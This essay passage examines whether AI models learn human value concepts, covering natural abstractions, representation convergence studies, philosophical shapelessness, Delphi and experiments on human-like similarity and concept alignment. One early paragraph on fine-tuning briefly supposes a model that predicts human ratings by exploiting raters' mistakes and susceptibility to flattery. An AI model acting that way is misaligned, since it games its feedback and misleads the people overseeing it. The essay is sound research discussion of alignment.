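Wentworth used the hypothesis to argue that ordinary training might produce an AI system with roughly the right values, an outcome he calls alignment by default. He first imagines a computer that simulates every molecule in a group of people. It could predict everything they do, including every argument they have about fairness, but nobody could point to the part of the simulation that represents fairness. A system can therefore predict well without having a usable concept.

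Real neural networks cannot track every molecule, so they must summarise. Researchers have found image networks in which a single unit or direction responds to trees, although nobody designed them that way. Wentworth expected something similar for human values, and gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of systems trained to predict would form a simple internal representation of them.

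The rest of the argument concerns fine-tuning. Suppose people rate the system's replies, and the ratings are a noisy measure of what they value. If the system already represents human values, using that representation may be the easiest way to predict the ratings. But it could predict them better by modelling the raters, including their mistakes and the flattery they fall for. For fine-tuning to work, the ratings must be accurate enough to pick out the right concept but too noisy for the system to learn the raters' habits. Wentworth thought there might be no such level of noise. He gave this step a 10 to 20 per cent chance of working if the first step succeeded, and the whole path about a 10 per cent chance.

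These numbers are guesses, but the drop between the steps is large. Even someone fairly optimistic that prediction would produce a representation of human values thought the system would probably not act on it.

### Wanting ghosts to be happy

In *The Pointers Problem*, Wentworth describes a difficulty in saying what it would mean for a system to learn someone's values. People care about things in the world, but they describe those things using concepts from their own picture of it. For example, a woman whose friend disappeared ten years ago wants him to be happy, even if she never finds out whether he is. She therefore values something she cannot observe.

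Suppose an AI system tries to learn a person's values by showing her pictures of possible worlds and asking her to rank them. She ranks a world low if the pictures include a news report about mass graves, but she cannot detect a massacre that nobody photographed. The system may conclude that she objects to news reports about massacres rather than the massacres themselves. To correct it, someone would have to explain that her ranking was about the victims, and the system would need a concept of the victims that matched hers.

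People sometimes care about things that don't exist. Wentworth imagines a man who wants ghosts to be happy. He wants this to be true, not just to believe it. If there are no ghosts, nothing in an accurate model of the world corresponds to what he cares about. A system that adopted his picture of the world instead would make bad predictions.

Some value concepts may have the same problem. If a man thinks moving a grave is wrong because it disturbs the dead person's spirit, a learner that studied only graves and soil would never discover what he objects to. But one that studied the man could learn his beliefs about spirits and predict his objections, without believing in spirits itself.

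Wentworth proposes natural abstractions as the answer for the other cases. The word "tree" refers to a pattern that occurs in many places on Earth, so even a very different mind could find the pattern and identify it as what people mean. He later explained that he claims only that the inputs to human values are natural abstractions. He is agnostic about whether the values themselves are, and admits that his argument for alignment by default communicated this distinction poorly. He also said that his 70 per cent estimate was meant to cover the inputs together with the general hypothesis, and raised it to at least 85 per cent.

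A judgment about fairness might depend on who did the work, how much food each person got and who was hungry. Two parents could agree on all of this and still disagree about whether a division was fair. Wentworth claims that other minds would recognise people, work, food and hunger, but this leaves open whether they would combine those concepts into anything like fairness.

This is a much weaker claim, but it is relevant to value concepts that a model could build from parts. If "species", "suffering" and "treating someone worse because of their group" are all natural, a model that had never encountered speciesism might have everything it needed to form the concept. But the experiments on combination suggest that a model can have all the parts and still fail to put them together.

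### Predicting people, or doing without them

When people say that a capable learner would arrive at human value concepts, they often mean either that it needs those concepts to predict humans or that it would form them even if it had never encountered humans.

*Best arguments against the Natural Abstractions Hypothesis applying to human values?* defends the claim that models will learn human value concepts because those concepts help predict what people do. A model trained on the whole internet has to predict quarrels, apologies, court cases and love letters, and people's values affect how nearly all of them turn out. The post argues that betrayal, autonomy and fairness are natural abstractions for such a model, just as trees are, because it is hard to imagine a simpler set of concepts that would predict so much human behaviour. It accepts that the concepts may be vague, and claims only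 that models will learn them about as vaguely as people do.

Wentworth agrees that a concept can become natural because influential people use it. If judges, trade unions and parents act on their ideas of fairness, those ideas affect things far from the people who hold them. A creature with no interest in fairness would still need the concept to understand why a factory has closed for the day.

This argument is fairly convincing, but it depends on the learner having plenty of evidence about people. The factory strike is evidence about fairness even if nobody in the text calls the wages unfair. So the argument supports the idea that a model could learn a value concept without labels or a name for it, as an outsider could learn the village's rule from its disputes. It gives no reason to think that a model could learn fairness from a text in which nobody ever acted on it, because the concept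 would not help the model predict anything in that text.

It also suggests that a model trained only on old books would mainly learn the value concepts that affected how people behaved at the time, including concepts that had no name yet, if some people already acted on them.

If learners that had never encountered people would still arrive at human value concepts, that would be much stronger support for representation without examples. If fairness were a natural concept in the way that a circle is, a model could discover it from any sufficiently rich data. But the best argument that fairness is natural in this way is the one about reciprocity, which applies only to creatures that have to cooperate. A model trained only on weather recordings would have no use for the concept of reciprocity, however capable it was.

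Wentworth thinks niceness and cooperation are more likely than human values as a whole to be natural abstractions, though he isn't very confident of this. He also accepts that they might be natural only in environments made up mostly of human minds. Even a learner that could observe people might ignore them. In the comments on his 2021 post, Wentworth says that an alien who watched the Earth but cared about nothing on its surface would probably not form the concept of a tree. If so, a capable learner needs both evidence about people and a reason to use it. Training a language model to predict text gives it a reason to model people, but a system trained only to control a power station may have none.

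### Snow, zero and imaginary islands

Human brains are almost identical compared with the range of possible minds, yet people's concepts differ between cultures. Some ancient cultures had no concept of zero. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia tracked a voyage between two islands by picturing a third and following its position relative to the stars. Another commenter on *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* recounts that some anthropologists took the third island for an emergency refuge, although it sometimes did not exist.

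If people differ this much, it seems optimistic to expect people and machines to agree. One commenter replied by distinguishing two versions of the hypothesis. In the "unique" version, there is one natural set of concepts for everybody. In the "useful" version, there is a limited number of good concepts, and different learners can choose different ones, as the navigators and the anthropologists did. The commenter rejected the unique version but was still hopeful, because an AI system might learn enough useful concepts to include the human ones.

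Folk categories fit the useful version fairly well. According to a comment on Sam and Jan's neuroscience-based series on natural abstractions, most preliterate cultures seem to have a word for "tree" but none for "plant" or "animal". So "animal", which Ryder needed for speciesism, may be a less obvious category than "tree", though a culture can have a concept without a word for it.

The reply is weaker for values. Wentworth regards the large differences in values between distant cultures as the main argument against human values being a natural abstraction. A learner that observed many cultures could represent what each considered fair, but somebody would still have to decide which culture's concept it should match.

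A related objection is that a learner's concepts depend on the data it has encountered. Wentworth gives the example of a tribe near the equator that has never seen snow and has no concept of it. He replies that if someone took the tribe to a snowy place, its members would immediately recognise snow as a distinct kind of thing.

This is a good defence of the hypothesis, but it implies that a learner with no instances of a natural abstraction may lack it. The hypothesis then predicts that the learner would need very few examples to acquire it. Researchers could test this by removing a value concept from a model's training data and counting how many cases the model needs to learn it. If the concept is natural, the model should need far fewer cases than it needs for an arbitrary rule of similar complexity, such as disapproving of gifts between people whose names begin with the same letter.

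The remaining objection is that several nearby concepts fit "human values" about equally well, including what people say they value, what they choose, what they approve of and what they would value after more thought. Wentworth argues that natural abstractions are roughly discrete. On his view, no other natural concept is almost the same as "tree", so a learner that gets close enough has clearly found that concept and not another.

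A critic in the comments doubted this and suggested that concepts should change gradually with a learner's values, senses and training. Wentworth answered with the example of sorting points on a graph into clusters. Different methods draw slightly different boundaries, but they tend to find one of a few groupings, such as six small clusters or two large ones, rather than something in between.

Even if he is right, discrete concepts can be very hard to tell apart in practice. "Unfair pay" and "pay that workers complain about" are different concepts, but they apply to many of the same cases. Only the first applies to an underpaid cleaner who is too frightened to complain. If cleaners like her rarely appear in the training text, a model could learn either concept and predict the text almost equally well.

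The problem may be worse when a concept is too complicated for a learner to represent in full. Another commenter pointed out that a summary that preserves everything doesn't depend on what its user wants, but a shorter one does, because somebody has to choose what to leave out. The commenter suspected that values matter most in these cases. For example, a company and its frightened cleaner might summarize fair pay differently, because the company could leave her out and she could leave out its profits.

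### Do models converge on the same representations?

If many learners form the same concepts, different neural networks should represent things in similar ways. In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become larger and more capable, an idea they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They reported convergence even between vision models and language models.

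A researcher could measure such agreement by giving 1,001 photographs to a vision model and their captions to a language model. For a photograph of a dog on a beach, she lists the ten other photographs with the closest activations in the vision model. She then lists the ten captions closest to the dog's caption in the language model. If four of those captions belong to photographs on the first list, the overlap is 40 per cent. For unrelated models, each caption would have about a 10 in 1,000 chance of matching, so the average overlap would be about 1 per cent. Other measures compare the whole arrangement of activations, including the distances between them.

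*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that larger models can get higher scores on many of these measures by chance. For measures of the whole arrangement, the score of two unrelated models grows roughly in proportion to d/n, where d is the number of activations in a layer and n is the number of test items. Researchers also often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match. Two models with 12 layers each have 144 pairs of layers, while two with 48 layers each have 2,304, so the deeper models are more likely to have a pair that matches well by chance.

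To correct for this, they repeatedly shuffled the test items so that, for example, each photograph had the wrong caption. The scores on shuffled items show how high a score can get by luck. If *s* is the real score and τ is a threshold that shuffled scores rarely exceed, the corrected score is

(s − τ) / (1 − τ),

or zero if *s* is below τ. A score of 0.40 shrinks to 0.08 if the threshold is 0.35, but only to 0.39 if the threshold is 0.02.

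After this correction, most of the apparent convergence in the overall arrangement of items disappeared. Vision and language models still agreed significantly on which items were near one another, but not on how near they were. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a more modest Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods.

Shared neighbourhoods would be useful but limited for value concepts, because two models could group similar wrongs together and still differ in how the groups relate to one another. For example, both might place underpaying a cleaner next to overcharging a tenant, but one might place them closer to theft than the other does.

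Later work disputes how to interpret the difference between local and global agreement. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue that conflicting results can come from different standards of agreement, and place these standards in a single mathematical framework. They support this with experiments on dozens of pretrained models and thousands of runs of simpler theoretical models. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that nobody can say whether the Platonic hypothesis is true until its supporters specify which differences between representations should count.

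That paper also notes that two representations can agree on one set of inputs and differ on another. Two models that represent ordinary photographs of dogs and beaches similarly may therefore still differ in how they represent a kind of injustice that was in neither model's training data.

Two models can agree without either having the right concept. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that convergence alone does not establish what a representation is about, and that relying on the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking a spurious correlation for a genuine representation. For example, two image classifiers that both learned to recognise wolves by the snow behind them would agree closely, even though both were detecting snow.

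### Reality or the internet?

The remaining convergence also has a more ordinary explanation. The models learn from data produced by humans, who photograph and write about the things that interest them. A vision model and a language model may agree about dogs because both learned from people who like dogs. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) adds that the test data contribute to the agreement, since a representation depends on both the model and the input it is processing.

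Supporters of the Platonic hypothesis can reply that broader data should reduce this bias. A model trained on satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, as well as holiday photographs, would represent more of the world. But people also chose where to point the satellites and which patients to scan, so the model's representations would still depend partly on human interests.

Comparing models with brains avoids only part of the problem. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) tests whether the factors that supposedly make models converge also make them more similar to human brain activity. Even a clear positive result would be hard to interpret here, because the models being compared with human brains learned from human writing.

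The shared data are not much of a problem for the claim about predicting people. That claim is that models learn human concepts from human text, and developers can reasonably expect this to continue if they keep training on human text. It might not hold for a system that learned mainly from simulations or from its own experiments. Models that all learned from the internet provide hardly any support for the claim about learners with no human data.

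*Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) moves the question to models that predict what will happen after an action. These models may allow a fairer test because their data could come from a simulated world with no human text or pictures.

A researcher could, for example, simulate three groups of animals that gather food. Animals in the first group would work with the same partners repeatedly and divide the food, those in the second would do the same but never meet the same partner twice, and those in the third would gather food alone. She would train a neural network to control each animal, then look for a direction in its activations that distinguishes getting less than a partner for the same work from merely being unlucky. If that direction appeared only in the animals with regular partners, something like unfairness would be a natural concept for creatures that have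 to cooperate, but not for every capable learner. She could not reward the animals for dividing the food equally, because that would build a human idea of fairness into the simulation.

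## Would a model extend a value concept to new cases as people do?

A model could have a value concept and still apply it differently from people in a case that nobody has labelled. Labelled examples cannot rule this out, because any limited set of them fits more than one concept.

Suppose a model learns "cruel" from cases with four yes-or-no features: whether somebody suffers, whether the person responsible knew they would, whether there was a good reason for it, and whether the sufferer agreed. That makes 2⁴ = 16 possible cases. A teacher labels twelve of them and leaves out the four in which the sufferer agreed but there was no good reason. Each of those four could be cruel or not, so there are 2⁴ = 16 ways to finish the job, all of which fit the teacher's labels perfectly. (If the teacher had left out five cases, there would be 32.)

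Two of these sixteen correspond to fairly simple rules. The first rule is that cruelty is knowingly making someone suffer without a good reason. The second is the same, except that it isn't cruelty if the person agreed to it.

| Case | First rule | Second rule |
|---|---|---|
| A jailer burns a prisoner for fun | Cruel | Cruel |
| A dentist drills a frightened child's tooth against his will | Not cruel | Not cruel |
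| A surgeon operates on a patient who has agreed to a painful recovery | Not cruel | Not cruel |
| A student club burns a new member, who has agreed to it in order to join | Cruel | Not cruel |

The first three cases are among the twelve with labels, but the initiation is not. Most people would probably call it cruel, but it is labelled cruel in only eight of the sixteen ways to finish the labelling. More examples of jailers and dentists would not change this. Only the assumptions that a learner starts with can favour one rule over the other. A preference for short rules would favour the first rule, which would be wrong wherever agreement does excuse pointless pain.

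Real cases have far more than four features. With twenty yes-or-no features, there are 1,048,576 possible cases. If a teacher labelled a million of them, the remaining 48,576 could be labelled in 2⁴⁸⁵⁷⁶ ways. People also learn from only some of the possible cases, yet they agree about many new ones, presumably because they start with similar assumptions. If Wentworth is right, natural abstractions would lead people and models to share some of those assumptions.

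### Can an outsider see the pattern?

The student club example is slightly flawed, because "no good reason" is already a value judgement. The philosopher John McDowell argued in 1981 that it may be impossible to replace such judgements with neutral descriptions.

The debate began with a passage by McDowell, which Väyrynen quotes in *Shapelessness in Context*. McDowell grants that two acts cannot differ in value unless they also differ in some other way, such as who got hurt or what somebody intended. But he denies that cruel acts must therefore share something that a person could describe without using value terms. Philosophers call this idea the shapelessness of value concepts. For example, pulling the wings off a fly, a parent's month of silence and a joke about a stammer may have nothing in common except that they are cruel. If so, someone could study any number of neutral descriptions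 of cruel acts and still be unable to tell whether a new act is cruel.

Shapelessness would be a problem for a learner that has only neutral facts, but there is little evidence for it. Väyrynen points out that McDowell claimed only to remove the prejudice that there must be a neutral pattern. Väyrynen finds no direct argument for shapelessness in the literature. The strongest claim he has seen anyone openly defend is that, for all we know, value concepts are shapeless, and he replies that, for all he knows, they are not.

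Other philosophers drew a second argument from McDowell's work. An outsider who does not share a community's values watches which acts the community calls tactful and tries to copy its use of the word. Suppose "tactful" means "has feature T, and is good because of T", where T can be described neutrally and all and only tactful acts have it. Then the outsider could ignore goodness and look for T. These philosophers find it hard to believe that this would work, so they conclude that "tactful" cannot have that meaning. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, thinks it is misleading to credit this argument to McDowell, whose main point was about all value concepts and not just thick ones.

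Roberts accepts the argument against this simple analysis, but describes two others that it does not refute. In the first, whether T makes an act good depends on the context in a way that no set of rules can capture. In the second, the word "tactful" specifies only a general sort of feature, such as concern for other people's feelings, and the community's evaluations determine which features of that sort count. On this second analysis there is a neutral pattern, and an outsider fails to find it only because it is very hard to detect.

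If no rules can capture the context, more data will help a neural network in familiar contexts but won't guarantee that it does well in new ones. But if the pattern is merely hard to detect, a large enough network with enough data might find it.

A language model also differs from the outsider in the argument, who has to work from neutral features, because it was trained on an enormous number of the insiders' own evaluations, including their reasons and disagreements. It can use those evaluations without agreeing with them, just as the pig farmer can predict what Ryder would say without agreeing with him. But when a case is unlike any the insiders have discussed, the model lacks their ability to react to it and see what they think.

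Väyrynen also argues that shapelessness, if it exists, is not special to values. Many different physical systems could support pain or belief, so the states people call by those names may have nothing in common that can be described without psychological words. In *Thick Concepts and Underdetermination*, he makes the related point that the descriptive part of a thick concept may leave open which cases the concept covers, and he expects this to happen whether or not evaluation is part of the word's meaning. His conclusions concern the philosophy of value, but they suggest that if shapelessness stopped a model from learning "cruel", it should also stop it from learning "belief". Language models seem to use "belief" quite competently.

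### Learning from finitely many cases

The best-known reply to McDowell is *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000), by Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith. A child hears people apply "cruel" to a limited number of cases and then applies it to new ones, and other people mostly agree with her. If the first cases had nothing in common, she could not have learned from them how to apply the word to new ones. The paper concludes that there must be a pattern, even if nobody can state it.

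People's value judgments could depend on the facts in complicated ways. In one example, someone learns that an act broke a promise and judges it wrong. Then she learns that breaking the promise saved a life, and she judges it right. Finally, she learns that many more people died as a result, and she judges it wrong again. A model trained only on the first two kinds of case would have no example of the second reversal, but it might infer it if it had learned that deaths matter and that their number matters.

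Jackson, Pettit and Smith's second argument is that shapelessness conflicts with a platitude about how the words that apply to a thing depend on what the thing is like. Tsu (2012) offers a limited defence of shapelessness against this argument in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*.

The argument from learning is partly convincing, but the pattern people learn may depend on their shared reactions as well as on the examples. Children may learn "fair" from adults partly because they share the same social instincts. People can learn "funny" from a limited number of jokes largely because they laugh at similar things, even though the jokes may have very little in common, and the same could be true of "cruel".

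A trained network's weights are numbers, and the arithmetic done with them uses no value terms. If a network sorted every possible case as people do, its weights would be a finite, neutral description of the pattern, though one billions of numbers long. McDowell did not have to consider this possibility in 1981, but he could reply that nobody would understand from the numbers why those cases belong together. That may well be true, but a model could extend the concept correctly without providing this understanding. He could also reply that no network has sorted every case this way.

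### From small networks to Delphi

In 2006, the philosopher Marcello Guarini trained small neural networks on short descriptions of killing and letting die, each labeled as acceptable or not, and then tested them on new descriptions. He gave them no moral principles. Guarini concluded that some cases can be classified without consulting principles, but that principles best explain how people reclassify a case after reconsidering it. The labels his networks learned from stayed the same, so the training didn't require them to reclassify anything.

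In 2021, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released Delphi, a much larger attempt, which they had trained on about 1.7 million human judgements of everyday situations. Human judges accepted about 92 per cent of its answers on situations left out of its training data. It could also adjust its answers to some changes of context. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as acceptable, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong.

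An early version of Delphi rated genocide as acceptable if it made everybody happy. Making everybody happy usually counts in an action's favor, and the model seems to have given the phrase its usual weight where it should have had none. Judging a bribe to be harmless because each of its parts is harmless would be a similar mistake.

A model can score 92 per cent and still give the genocide answer because the test situations came from the same sources as the training situations. If one question in fifty is strange and a model gets every strange question wrong, it can still score 98 per cent. In the student club example, a test drawn from the same sources as the training data would mostly contain more jailers and dentists. To find out whether a model extends "cruel" as people do, researchers would have to remove a whole category of cases from the training data, such as all pointless suffering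 that the sufferer agreed to, and test the model on that category.

### Which cases are alike?

Learners can differ in which labelled cases they treat as similar to a new one. A learner that finds the initiation similar to the jailer's burning will classify it as cruel, while one that finds it similar to a painful tattoo probably won't. Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, tested whether learners do better on new cases when their similarity judgments are closer to people's.

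Wynn and colleagues wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or demanding an Oscar after winning a Golden Globe. Two hundred people rated how similar the actions were. Another 200 rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten scales, including morality, fairness, honesty, loyalty and compassion. The researchers also obtained similarity scores for the same actions from 20 language models. GPT-4's scores were closest to people's similarity ratings, with a rank correlation of 0.40, and the lowest correlation for any model was 0.06.

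They then gave each model's similarity scores to a simple learning program. In each of 1,000 rounds, the program chose one of several actions and got feedback on roughly how people had rated it. It got this feedback for only 25 of the actions, and then had to choose among the other 25 without any.

In a simplified version, the program predicts the rating of a new action by averaging the ratings it knows, giving more weight to similar actions. Suppose it knows that people give 10 to stealing a quarter and 80 to paying for a cup of coffee. The new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver after a ride. With a weight of 0.8 on the theft and 0.2 on the coffee, it predicts

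0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24.

If its similarities come mainly from shared words such as "pay", the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7. It then predicts

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 80 = 59,

which puts cheating the taxi driver on the good side of the scale. The feedback was the same both times.

As expected, the program generally chose better among new actions when its similarities were more human-like. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. It was positive on nine of the ten scales, though a few, such as enjoyability and popularity, hardly measure value concepts. For difficulty it was −0.24, which Wynn and colleagues describe as not statistically significant. They suspect that people differ too much in what they find difficult for a shared human standard to help. If they are right, human-like similarities may also help less with values that people judge very differently.

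The similarities between old and new actions mattered most. When the researchers compared models with people only on pairs of one old and one new action, the correlation for morality rose to 0.77, compared with 0.50 for pairs of old actions. Their mathematical analysis had predicted this difference, which makes sense because models use the similarities between old and new actions to extend judgements to new cases. But labels on the old cases do the least to correct these similarities.

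The models with more human-like similarities might just have been better models overall. To check this, Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's similarity scores towards people's, and the program's performance improved for every model. This is good evidence that the similarities themselves made the difference. But people may have rated theft and fraud as similar partly because both are wrong. The human similarities would then already contain some of the moral judgement that the program was supposed to learn.

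Human similarity judgments were not always enough, either. When the program used them directly, it chose new actions that people had rated below 50 for fairness in only about 3 of 1,000 rounds, but it chose actions rated below 50 for compassion in about 410. Many of these may have been near misses, since the average compassion rating of its choices was about 58, but 410 is still a large number for a program that used human judgments.

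In a separate test, nine chat models, including GPT-4o and several versions of Llama 3, read the actions and chose for themselves. They almost never picked an immoral one, and most averaged less than one per run. With so few mistakes, the correlation between human-like similarities and reward fell to 0.1. These models are old, and a current model would presumably find the test just as easy. We would learn little from it about new cases anyway, because the actions came from a published set of moral examples that the models may have seen in training, and most are easy to judge. All the ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

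### Alice and the unlocked door

A learner that judges similarity exactly as people do can still misread the examples they give it if it overlooks what they believed at the time. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023) illustrate this in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*. Alice wants coffee and much prefers a small bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through a building she wrongly assumes is locked, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows the building is unlocked will conclude that she prefers fast food.

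The observer can still make this mistake after seeing evidence against it. Suppose the observer sees Alice make three trips in different parts of town. On the first, the bakery and the fast-food restaurant both open onto the street, and she goes to the bakery. On the other two, the bakery is behind an unlocked building, and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. Assume she picks her favourite 90 per cent of the time when she thinks she can reach both, and always picks the fast-food restaurant when she thinks she can't reach the bakery. The table gives the probability of the three trips under each explanation.

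| Alice prefers | Does she know that the buildings are unlocked? | Probability of the three trips |
|---|---|---|
| The bakery | Yes | 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.009 |
| The bakery | No | 0.9 × 1 × 1 = 0.900 |
| Fast food | Yes | 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.081 |
| Fast food | No | 0.1 × 1 × 1 = 0.100 |

An observer who assumes that Alice knows about the buildings compares only the rows marked "Yes". If he started with no opinion about her taste, he now thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that she prefers fast food, since 0.081 / (0.081 + 0.009) = 0.9. An observer who starts out thinking all four explanations are equally likely compares all four rows. The two bakery rows add up to 0.909 out of a total of 1.09, so he thinks there is an 83 per cent chance that she prefers the bakery. He also concludes that she probably doesn't know about the doors.

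Rane and colleagues ran simulations of this kind in grid mazes, with shortcuts that only some simulated walkers noticed. The program that inferred only preferences was confidently wrong about walkers who couldn't reach their favourite goal without a shortcut they had missed. The program that also inferred what the walkers had noticed got these cases right, and did about as well as the first program in the others. When 100 people watched the same routes, 70 per cent identified the preference correctly when the walker had missed a necessary shortcut, compared with 98 or 99 per cent in the other three cases. So people do reason about what others have noticed, though not always correctly.

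The paper also gives a limit on how costly the mistake can be for a learner that acts on what it has inferred:

loss ≤ γ · R / (1 − γ)² · D.

*R* is the largest reward at stake, *D* measures how far the person's picture of the situation differs from the real one, and γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the future counts. The loss can be up to 90 times *R* × *D* with γ = 0.9, and up to 9,900 times *R* × *D* with γ = 0.99. These are worst cases, not predictions, but they show how a small misunderstanding can cause a large loss when a system plans far ahead.

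The researchers told the simulated observer exactly what a walker might have overlooked, which made its task easier. They acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person could overlook. Someone could also object that Alice has the concept of an unlocked door and is only missing a fact.

Suppose an underpaid cleaner says her pay is fair because she doesn't know that a colleague earns twice as much for the same work. A model that learned from her remark without considering what she knew could conclude that "fair" covers pay like hers. It would then keep calling such pay fair even after she saw her colleague's payslip and changed her mind. To extend the concept as she would, the model has to represent what she believed when she used the word.

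### When people have to revise the concept

The cleaner changes her verdict because she learns a fact, but sometimes people have all the relevant facts and must still decide what to do with a concept that no longer fits. In 2022, Robert Miles, who makes educational videos about AI safety, argued that a system trained only on factual questions could not predict such decisions.

Miles was criticizing the hope that people could supervise powerful AI systems without first teaching them human values. The system would learn human concepts from factual questions, such as whether a diamond is still on its pedestal. People could then ask it what a plan would lead to and use their own values to decide whether to go ahead. But a plan might lead to a situation so strange that people would have to revise their concepts to describe it. Miles claims that how they revise them depends on what they value.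 Since the training questions deliberately leave values out, their answers cannot determine how people would describe the new situation.

If a machine gradually replaced every atom of the diamond with an identical atom from elsewhere, people could disagree about whether the diamond was still on the pedestal. An insurer, who cares about the market price, would say that it was, but a widow whose husband dug it up himself would say that it was gone. They would agree about every atom, and no set of ordinary questions about diamonds and pedestals would show which of them was right.

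People revise concepts when circumstances change, as American law did with the ownership of the air. A more serious example is the definition of death. Once ventilators could keep a patient's heart beating after the brain had permanently stopped working, doctors had to decide whether such a patient was dead. In 1968, a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that irreversible loss of brain function should count as death. Its reasons included the burden of care on families and hospitals, and the problems the old definition caused for organ transplants. The committee's answer to a seemingly factual question therefore depended partly on what its members thought was important.

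Some revisions depend less on values. In 2006, astronomers stopped counting Pluto as a planet after they had found other bodies like it beyond Neptune. A learner that knew a lot about astronomy and how astronomers classify things could perhaps have predicted this. Miles could reply that astronomers value a useful classification, but a system could learn that kind of value from factual writing about science. His claim is more convincing for "dead" than for "planet". Researchers could test his claim by describing the same strange cases to people who agree on the facts but have very different values. If both groups revised the concept in the same way, the revision would not depend on the values that divide them.

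It is also hard to keep values out of factual data. The choice of questions reveals something about values, since people ask about the diamond and not about the dust on the pedestal. Facts about people reveal much more. "Would the widow accept a copy?" and "Did the family object when the doctors turned off the ventilator?" are both factual questions, but a learner could infer a lot about values from enough answers to questions like these. Miles's argument therefore works best for a system that learns only from questions about objects. It is weaker for a language model, whose training text is full of people explaining what they care about.

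Such text still leaves gaps. A widow may have written for years about her marriage without considering what she would say if someone replaced the atoms in her diamond. But the argument shows only that the data do not determine her answer. A model might predict it correctly if its assumptions about what matters in a keepsake are close enough to hers.

Researchers could measure how much missing value judgements matter by training two copies of a small model. The first would learn from factual questions about familiar situations, with questions about people's attitudes removed as far as possible. The second would learn from the same questions plus value judgements about the same situations. Both would then predict how a panel of people describes strange new situations after discussing them. If the first copy did as well as the second, that would count against Miles's conclusion. If the second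 did much better, the value judgements would have taught it something that the factual questions did not.

Historical language models could provide another test, because some of the revisions they would have to predict have already happened. A researcher could describe ventilators to a model trained only on text from before 1931, then ask whether a patient with a beating heart and a dead brain is alive. She would have to decide whose answer to compare the model's with, since Japan did not pass a law allowing doctors to take organs from brain-dead donors until 1997, almost thirty years after the Harvard committee's report.
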